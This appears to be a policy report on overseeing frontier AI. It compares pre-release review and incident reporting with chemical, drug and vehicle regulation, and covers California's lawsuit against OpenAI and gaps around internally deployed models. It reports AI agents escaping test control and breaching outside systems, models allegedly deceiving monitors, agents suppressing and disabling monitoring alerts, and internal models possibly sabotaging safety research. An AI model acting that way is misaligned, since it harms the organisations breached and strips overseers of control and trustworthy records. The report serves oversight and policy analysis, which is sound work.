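Congress changed the system in June 2016. EPA must now make a formal finding on the risk of every new chemical before a company can manufacture it, so the notice has become an application for approval. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that before 2016 the agency made findings on about 20% of submissions and dropped the rest from further review, which allowed those chemicals onto the market.

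| | Notice, to 2005 | Approval, June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If EPA has not decided after 90 days | The company may go ahead | The company has to wait |
| Cases | About 32,000 chemicals submitted | 2,267 notices completed |
| Restricted, barred or withdrawn | About 11% | About 66% |
| Allowed without restrictions | Most | 34% |

EPA therefore has much more control over new chemicals than before. It has used that control mainly to set conditions, restricting 1,001 of the 2,267 chemicals and barring only 23, some of them until the company produced more data. A federal appeals court later overturned nine of the 23 orders. Companies withdrew another 466 notices.

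The sixfold rise in the share of chemicals that EPA restricted, barred or saw withdrawn doesn't show how much safer chemicals became, because EPA can restrict a chemical when it lacks information, and nobody knows how many of the restricted chemicals would have caused harm. The industry also disputes how sure EPA has to be about a chemical's risk. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), Engler told a Senate committee on behalf of a coalition of companies that the law does not clearly separate a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk from one that is "not likely" to. In *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 "not likely" findings in roughly the first half of 2026.

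The extra control has also come with long delays. From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The report attributes the delays partly to gaps in workforce planning. EPA's workload had grown about fivefold, and the agency struggled to recruit and train enough people. It still had 571 cases waiting on 1 June 2026.

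For *New Chemicals Program* (2025), GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 said they had experienced delays. Six said the reviews gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. That advantage matters for safety as well as business, because the older chemical may be more dangerous. GAO did not check the companies' claims, and 19 companies cannot represent the whole industry.

The previous section's proposal to let developers release a model when its review period ends would work much like the chemicals law before 2016. A rule that made them wait for a decision would work like the current law. EPA receives about 500 notices and other applications a year, and a regulator of frontier AI would receive far fewer. But a nine-month delay would do much more damage to an AI model than to a chemical that a company expects to sell for decades.

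### Drugs with problems that appeared after approval

Drugs go through a much more thorough review. A company has to test a new medicine on patients and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective before selling it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured what this process misses by following all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years.

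Of the medicines studied, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event after approval, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent warning on an American drug label), or a public safety announcement by the FDA. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were announcements, and only three were withdrawals. Half of the affected medicines had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

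Some of these problems were almost impossible to find earlier. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that nobody in the trial has the reaction is about 74%. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will die from it. A longer review of the same trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because the evidence doesn't exist until more people use the drug.

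In one study, medicines that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline had safety events at nearly twice the rate of the others. This could mean that officials rush as a deadline approaches, in which case any AI review with a fixed time limit could have the same problem. But the medicines approved near the deadline could also have been the more difficult cases, which tend to take longest. Medicines with especially quick reviews had fewer safety events than the rest. The study could not determine which explanation was correct.

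Most of the medicines counted in the 32% figure stayed on the market because doctors could still use them safely with better warnings, so the figure isn't a failure rate for approval. The study had no comparison group of medicines sold without approval, so it can't show how many dangerous drugs the FDA kept out or companies abandoned during trials. It does show that a regulator still has much to learn after a demanding review, even with agreed methods and a product whose chemistry stays the same.

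A review of an AI model would probably miss at least as much, because developers keep changing the model and customers use it in ways no tester tried. But evidence from use could arrive faster. A popular model may have millions of users within days, and its developer can search their conversations, whereas the FDA often depends on doctors to notice and report problems. If AI problems did take four years to appear, most developers would already have replaced the model.

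Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug when a warning arrives, whereas nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars had official approval too, but the company obtained it by cheating. American carmakers and importers need an EPA certificate for each model year, and they run most of the emissions tests themselves. In the standard test, a car follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them again on the road.

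In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between road and laboratory emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to measure the emissions of diesel cars in ordinary driving. They put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the researchers' laboratory tests.

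Three cars are a very small sample, and the measurements could not show why the two Volkswagens polluted so much more on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulators tested them again and found emissions were still too high. According to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after EPA and California made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. By then it had sold about 482,000 of the cars in the United States over roughly seven years.

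Neither kind of regulation would have been enough on its own in this case. The approval test missed the problem for years because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would be. Measurements on the road revealed the problem, but the company kept making excuses for more than a year after they were published. Regulators got an admission by refusing to approve its next product. An AI regulator would have similar leverage if it could hold back a developer's next model until the developer explained a problem with the current one, but none of the American AI laws gives officials that power.

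The researchers also had advantages that people who test AI models lack. The law set a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides, and their instruments could measure whether a car exceeded it. No law sets such a limit for how much help an AI model may give a hacker. The researchers could also test ordinary cars without Volkswagen's help. Outsiders can buy access to many AI models, but a developer can see who is testing a hosted model and close the account. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software deliberately, whereas an AI model may behave differently when tested even if nobody planned it.

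### How similar are these cases to frontier AI?

| | Number of companies or products | Does the product change after review? | Agreed tests | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | About 3,200 mergers a year in Wollmann's data | No, each merger is a single event | Measures of market concentration | Slow; markets change over years |
| Chemicals | About 500 notices and other applications a year | The chemical stays the same, but its uses and volume may grow | Standard toxicity tests, which companies often did not run | Slow; chemicals may sell for decades |
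| Drugs | About 22 new medicines a year in the Downing study | The drug stays the same, but more kinds of patient may take it | Clinical trials | Slow; development takes years |
| Diesel cars | A few dozen carmakers | Little, apart from software updates | Legal limits and a standard laboratory test | New models every year |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Yes, often | Few, and experts dispute what they show | New models within months |

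The main thing that makes AI easier to regulate is the small number of developers. An agency could assign a permanent team to each one, which would be impossible with thousands of mergers a year. A frontier developer would also be easier to notice than a company buying two dialysis clinics, although smaller developers below the legal thresholds might go unnoticed.

The lack of agreed tests is probably a greater obstacle than the speed of change. In the dialysis study, the FTC could estimate from patient numbers how much competition a merger would remove, and its decisions closely followed that estimate. Companies could make the same calculation and drop a merger they expected the FTC to oppose. An AI developer cannot make a similar prediction until officials say which test results would lead them to act. Notice would therefore deter fewer dangerous releases, even if officials had the power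 to stop them.

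## What has monitoring afterwards caught, and how late?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accessed external computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing them. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how long it can take for anyone else to find out after a developer loses control of a model.

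| Incident | When it happened | Who knew, and when | Whom the news reached, and when | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July at the latest | The public, 30 July | Unlikely in California; possible under the EU Code |
| Google's Gemini reached an outside system in a test | May | Google, by September at the latest | The public, when Google confirmed it in September | Unlikely in California; possible under the EU Code |
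| An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | OpenAI or a third party, some time after the Hugging Face attack | The Australian government, 10 September, 84 days later | Unlikely in California; possible under the EU Code |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July | The public, 16 July (the attack) and 21 July (OpenAI's role) | California, only if the deception category applied; possible under the EU Code |

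The Hugging Face attack was the last of these incidents to happen and the first to become public. Anthropic announced its breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in that attack. The first breach was in April, so the announcement came between 91 and 120 days after it. Google's disclosure took between three and five months. If the April breaches had been public in May, OpenAI would have had about two months to check its own test environments before the Hugging Face attack, though it might not have used the time.

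Each delay consists of the time until somebody notices the incident and the time from then until they tell the people affected. A legal deadline for reporting can shorten only the second part. In the Hugging Face case, the first part made up almost all of the delay. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents nine days after it began and told the public the next day. In the Australian case, both parts may have been long. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company and third parties identified similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. At least 25 of the 84 days had therefore passed before anyone noticed, and up to 59 may have passed between the discovery and the message to the Australian government.

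The Hugging Face attack was also unusually easy to notice. Roughly 700 of the about 1,200 agents using a shared message board joined the attack and took some 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, according to a summary of the lawsuit in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. That is nearly five actions a minute against a technology company. A single agent that reads non-public data on a government website leaves far fewer traces. Monitoring afterwards probably finds the most noticeable incidents first, so these four cases cannot show how long a typical incident goes unnoticed.

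One discovery can lead to others, however. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the disclosure resulted from the company's review of unexpected behaviour by its models. Records of an incident may exist for months before anyone has a reason to look at them.

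### Did anyone have to report these incidents?

California's law probably did not require a report on most of these incidents, because none is known to have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. Only the law's deception category, which does not require injury, might apply. The state alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive their monitors. If a model did so in the Hugging Face case and the rest of the definition was met, OpenAI had until 4 August, 15 days after the discovery on 20 July, to tell the state's emergency office. Such reports are confidential, so the public would not learn whether OpenAI had sent one.

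New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. The EU's Code of Practice fits the Hugging Face incident better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if they hurt nobody. It is less clear whether the Code covers an experimental model that no customer in the EU can use. One of the two models in the Hugging Face test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

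Ordinary data-breach laws help little here because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify others of an intrusion, and it cannot do so if it has not noticed one. In the Australian case, the developer was much better placed to know about the intrusion because the agent was its own.

### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office described as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. He sued on 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena and 18 weeks after the attack ended.

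The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, despite knowing that they were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means that it believes them to be true but may not know them first-hand.

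The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law on its first page, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites there the Civil Code's section on ending a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

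The state brought neither claim under SB 53, its law on frontier AI. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state has good reasons to base its case on older statutes.

The Hugging Face case shows that SB 53's reporting duty is an awkward fit for an attack that injured nobody. The law's requirement that developers follow their published safety frameworks looks more promising. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. But a company writes its own framework and can dispute what the words mean. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune (2026), that it had complied and that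 its safety report on the model was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The older laws also offer different remedies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while under the Unfair Competition Law the state is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers a statement misled. The state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

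An order of that kind could give California more control over how OpenAI tests its models than SB 53 does. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. A lawsuit about a past accident can therefore lead to rules for future tests, but only after the state persuades a court.

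### The 80 incidents and the missing answers

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to the complaint. The state's press release put the number at "at least 80", and Bonta has called the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

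Without details, a regulator can do little with a count of 80 losses of control. The failure rate would be 8% if OpenAI had run 1,000 tests of agents, but 0.008% if it had run a million. Even if the regulator knew the rate, one attack on a hospital would matter more than dozens of harmless visits to public websites. The state would need to know what each agent did, which systems it reached, how long it went unnoticed and whether OpenAI told the owners.

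The state alleges that OpenAI refused to describe in detail all the incidents it knew about, and instead answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen" external messages about selected incidents. The attorney general's office says the full scale of the problem is therefore unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

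OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI has published a detailed technical report and commissioned a separate independent one, which is more than most companies do after a security failure. But a subpoena is supposed to let the state choose which questions are answered, rather than leaving that choice to a report's writers.

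No court has tested any of these allegations. Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but this was not a step in the case. Evidence may also come from the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, and from 15 other states, which have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Myrow notes that federal inquiries of this kind can take years.

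If the case reaches trial, the court will have to consider whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it "unprecedented" when it announced its role. The answer would also help settle how much care other developers must legally take during testing.

### What can an incident reveal that a review cannot?

A pre-release review examines a model that a company is about to offer to customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at an earlier stage, during the kind of testing that produces evidence for such a review. A reviewer who arrived shortly before launch would have been too late to prevent the attack.

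Officials were examining other models while some of the 2026 incidents were still unknown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after the US government had helped to test its safeguards. The first of Anthropic's three breaches had already happened, but the public did not hear of it for another 51 days. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal eight days before the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Officials had asked for the launch to be limited after seeing the company's plans. They could not have asked about either incident unless the developer had noticed it and told them.

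Incidents can also show whether a company does what it has promised. Before July, outsiders had no easy way to check OpenAI's assurances about constant oversight. By the company's own account, Hugging Face had to tell it about the attack, which is strong evidence that the oversight failed at least once. This doesn't show whether OpenAI knowingly misled anyone. OpenAI's published framework was still useful because it gave the state a standard for judging the company, and the attack then supplied evidence that the company may not have met it.

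Real incidents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Testing one agent on one task may not show what hundreds of agents do together. Rare drug reactions are also discovered only in wider use, but the patients affected have at least received an approved drug, while Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's experiment.

Outsiders can sometimes catch a possible breach much faster. The watchdog group made its claim about GPT-5.3-Codex within five days of the model's release, because it could compare OpenAI's safety report with the framework. But this method works only for facts that a company has published, and a new model's safety report is unlikely to include an agent's escape that nobody noticed.

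### What if the developer does not notice, or does not tell?

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer loses control of its agents 100 times in a year, notices 60 of the cases and reports 15 to the authorities. A law requiring it to report every case it noticed would raise the number of reports to 60, but the authorities would still not know about the other 40. The developer could also reduce its reports by looking less carefully. If it noticed only 30 cases, it could comply with the law by reporting those 30, and the authorities would not know about the other 70.

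The old American chemicals law similarly rewarded companies for not looking for problems. But in its lawsuit, California treats inadequate monitoring as part of the offence. If the state wins, developers could no longer assume that it was safer not to look.

Incidents may also become harder to notice. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. If an agent can switch off the system that records its actions, even an honest developer may have nothing to report, and an inspector who later asks for the records will find the same gap.

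A developer may have information about a danger and not pass it on, a problem that better monitoring would not solve. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These too are allegations, and they concern a user's behaviour rather than an agent's. But the case shows why a regulator needs to ask what a company noticed and, separately, what it did with the information.

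Some evidence can reach officials without the developer's help. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. Employees may know about incidents their company has not disclosed, and Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. In a lawsuit, each side can also demand documents and testimony from the other during discovery. Ho expects this could produce a fuller account of what happened, but Myrow says the public may see much less of the evidence if the parties settle before trial.

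But punishing companies for what they disclose might lead other developers to keep fewer records or say less to officials. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents is now among the most damaging facts in the case against it. Bonta has so far sued only OpenAI, though he said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional mistakes. A comparable rule for AI could protect prompt, complete reports while leaving developers liable for the harm itself or for hiding an incident.

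### OpenAI's disclosure policy and the proposed federal law

In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a policy on disclosing incidents. According to the Associated Press, its response to the Hugging Face attack has also included a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Such a framework supports disclosure because employees can only report an incident if they recognise it as one. OpenAI says it has notified affected organisations and published its findings.

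The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which incidents qualify and can change what it discloses. But a public promise can have legal consequences. California cites OpenAI's assurances about safe testing to argue that the company misled people, and a state could make the same argument if OpenAI broke a promise to disclose. The state would first have to learn of an incident OpenAI hadn't disclosed, which is the problem the policy is meant to solve.

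Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a stronger proposal in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026, a week after OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees about the most serious ones. If those 48 hours began when the developer's report arrived, Congress would hear within nine days of the discovery.

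The bill appears to cover much more than California's definition. A security breach or a dangerous capability could be reportable before anyone was hurt, which could give officials some warning before a disaster. Its reach would depend on the Commerce Department, which would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with AI developers and other experts. Developers know best which events are unusual, but they have an interest in high thresholds. If the department covered only models on the market, many incidents in testing would not have to be reported under the law.

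The bill would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 27 July, six days after the company told the public. In the Australian case, the effect depends on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. If it did so on 14 July, it would have had to tell the Commerce Department by 21 July, about seven weeks before the Australian government heard. If it did so in the first week of September, the bill would hardly have changed the timing.

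Even a prompt report would not necessarily reach the victim. Under the bill, as PYMNTS describes it, information goes to the Commerce Department and Congress. A hospital or foreign government whose systems an agent had entered would have to rely on the developer or American officials to tell it. The victim needs to know soonest, because it has to find out what the agent took and secure its systems.

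## Does either approach reach models used only inside the company?

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents because the agents attacked its systems. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's agents also left traces outside the company when they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. A model that works only on its developer's own code and data leaves no such traces, so outsiders have no reason to investigate.

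Developers increasingly use models inside the company. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at leading companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that it used Mythos Preview widely inside the company while still developing it, and that the model made staff about four times as productive on average.

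The versions that staff use can also be riskier than the ones customers get. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. If a model with that access were misaligned or controlled by an attacker, it could sabotage safety research, hide weaknesses in software or corrupt its successor's training data. This might then harm customers who use a later product.

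Neither approach works well for models used only inside the company. A developer that never releases a model may never have to write a transparency report or a Model Report about it. Monitoring relies on customers, outside researchers, journalists and rivals, none of whom see the model. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear power and medicines are overseen differently. Government inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit trial plans before trials begin.

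### The circular problem

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found the same gaps in all four. The rules don't make clear which internal uses they cover. Companies assess a model at particular moments, although it keeps changing. And officials have no independent way to learn which internal models exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

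A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority before it demands information, checks compliance and then enforces the rules. Its authority over an internal model may depend on how much computing power the company used to train the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. Only the company knows these facts, and the regulator can't demand them until it has established its authority.

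Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations to automate its own research and never lets anyone else use it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company would arguably have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and weights on request, but the department would first have to know to ask. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break such a law for years, until an employee spoke up or the company released something.

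The problem is less severe for well-known companies. Officials don't need a disclosure to know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, and New York's register will list other large developers that file. The register won't show which models each developer is running internally.

A company that sells nothing would be much harder to reach. The main duties in the state laws depend on revenue, and money from investors is not revenue. A startup could raise $5 billion, spend it on a model for its own research and never have to send the states a summary of the risks.

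### What the laws cover

California and New York address internal use most directly. Both define deployment as giving a model to a third party, but they add separate duties for models that stay inside the company. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

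Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many employees have access, how many hours the model runs or how heavily the company relies on its work. A developer might describe six months of constant use as testing. The quarterly summaries, however, cover internal use of any extent.

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models. The act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, which seems to leave out internal ones. But under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this brings most internal models under the act, since companies usually connect them to tools and other systems.

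The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research assistant qualifies for this exception. The AI Office could answer that a model that helps build every new product is essential to those products. Even on the broader reading, the act covers internal use only within the EU, so a developer that used the model solely in California might fall outside it.

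Kwon and Casper also read the Code as requiring a Model Report only when a model actually reaches the market. For an internal model, the AI Office would mainly receive the company's general safety framework. This is hard to reconcile with their view that internal use can itself count as placing a model on the market, and regulators will have to resolve the question. If the company later releases the model, its Model Report must describe how the company has used it, including in developing other models, but any harm from internal use may already have happened by then.

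Some of these rules have changed since January.

| Rules | Change since January 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers on the default schedule should have sent about three sets of summaries by December | A way for officials to check the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor signed the amended text in March; a developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule | Information on particular internal models, unless the new office writes rules requiring it |
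| Illinois's SB 315 | Became law in July, with outside audits from 2028 and protection for whistleblowers | Any duty for auditors to test a model |
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office gained enforcement powers in August | A settled answer on purely internal models |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 | Enforcement against models that never leave the company |

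The most important change is in Illinois, where an auditor should be able to check whether a company carried out the internal assessments it promised in its framework. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification in California's or New York's law.

### What can officials learn from a quarterly summary?

The summaries of risk from internal use are the only routine reports in the state laws from which officials can learn about a model the company never releases. In a typical summary, the company might say that it assessed its newest model for sabotage and cyberattacks, judged the risk low and relies on automated monitoring.

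Officials would not learn from the summary how many copies of the model were running, which systems the copies could change, or how often the monitoring failed. The laws require summaries, not the underlying test data, methods or incident logs. California's officials may pass a summary to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but the recipients would get no more detail than the officials had.

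Developers also only have to summarise the assessments they make, so a company that made no new assessment in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise. Its framework should commit it to assessing internal use, but the company decides how often.

A quarterly schedule works poorly for internal models. Customers want a product to stay stable between versions, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, give it new tools and let it direct other models. It can also make several variants of one model and change each separately. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company doesn't have to report this before the next quarterly disclosure if it regards each change as too small to matter.

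Small changes add up quickly. Suppose a company treats a 20% improvement in a test score as significant, and its engineers improve an internal model's score by 10% every two weeks. No single update counts as significant, but six updates in twelve weeks raise the score by 77%. A model that solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks at its last assessment would now solve about 35.

Under this schedule, officials may also learn late that a company has started relying on a new model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before giving staff wide access to it. If a company sent its summary on 31 March and gave staff wide access to a new model on 2 April, officials might not hear about it until 30 June, 89 days later. Monthly summaries would shorten the wait to about four weeks but would be just as hard to check.

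### What should developers disclose about internal models?

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures that could give the summaries more substance. The list covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it. This extension is sensible because a model that is fairly safe as a chatbot may be dangerous when it can change the code that trains its successor.

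| Category | What developers would disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are much stronger; scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of computing power for running models inside the company that goes to internal models | Rivals learn about research strategy and future models, and may speed up their own work; the tests are expensive to run |
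| Usage | The tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Rivals learn about valuable working methods; evidence of weak human oversight may attract criticism or investigation |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Attackers or misaligned models may learn how to evade the safeguards; poor results damage the company's reputation |
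| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how the company reviews its rules | Poor practices become visible, so companies may avoid examining themselves closely; a company may excuse its own rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones |

To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a general account and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted outside experts. This should protect trade secrets and security fairly well. It would help less with embarrassing information, because a company with poor safeguards may want to hide them from the regulator most of all.

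If a developer will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start by asking which behaviours it monitors for and how it would respond, where its internal models are more capable than its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of its training process human experts review. The last question may be the most useful for enforcement, because the answer is a number an inspector could compare with the company's records.

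They want a new report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They mention a proposal to define a significant change as one that invalidates the company's earlier argument that the model is safe. When little has changed, a short report could mostly reaffirm that argument. But the company would still judge whether its own argument had failed, and it might rush its reports if changes were frequent.

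Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could count against them later. This seems optimistic, since a false statement can count against a company only if someone discovers the truth. Outsiders could measure the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road, but they can't test an internal model unless the company gives them access.

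### Proposals for federal reporting on automated AI research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed making much of this compulsory. Its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published on 10 August 2026, covers companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the test is based on spending rather than revenue, it would cover the startup in the earlier example. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on an ARI framework that also aims to show Washington more of AI's role in developing new models.

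ARI gives three reasons for singling out automated research. Faster research could increase every other danger, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, before regulators updated their standards. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so officials have limited time to set up reporting. Experts also disagree about whether AI that improves AI would lead to runaway progress or soon stall, and the evidence is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private.

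The blueprint copies the system for American public companies, which report to investors every quarter and soon after a major event. A developer that discovered a significant change in how far it had automated its research would have to report it within four business days. In the earlier example, officials could learn about the new model in early April instead of at the end of June.

The filings would focus on figures an inspector could check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that people examine. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes to its code each week and staff examine 500 of them, or 5%. If the agents start making 40,000 changes a week and staff still examine 500, the share falls to 1.25%. Officials would see that human oversight was weakening even if nothing had gone wrong.

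That percentage would not measure how carefully staff looked. ARI therefore adds a test of meaningful oversight, based on whether people can intervene before the company uses an AI system's work, have enough time and information to judge that work, and keep real control over the system's decisions.

Most of the information would stay confidential, and the public would see only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This would reduce the risk that a company says less because its admissions may be used against it, a risk that California's lawsuit against OpenAI has made more obvious. Regulators could also examine a company when a filing worried them. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's internal use for 72 hours, and for longer if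 they asked a court for an extension.

The emergency power to halt a model is likely to be the most controversial part. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. But it supports transparency and calls for Congress to legislate on how companies manage and report the risks of automated research, so its warning applies more to the emergency power than to the filings.

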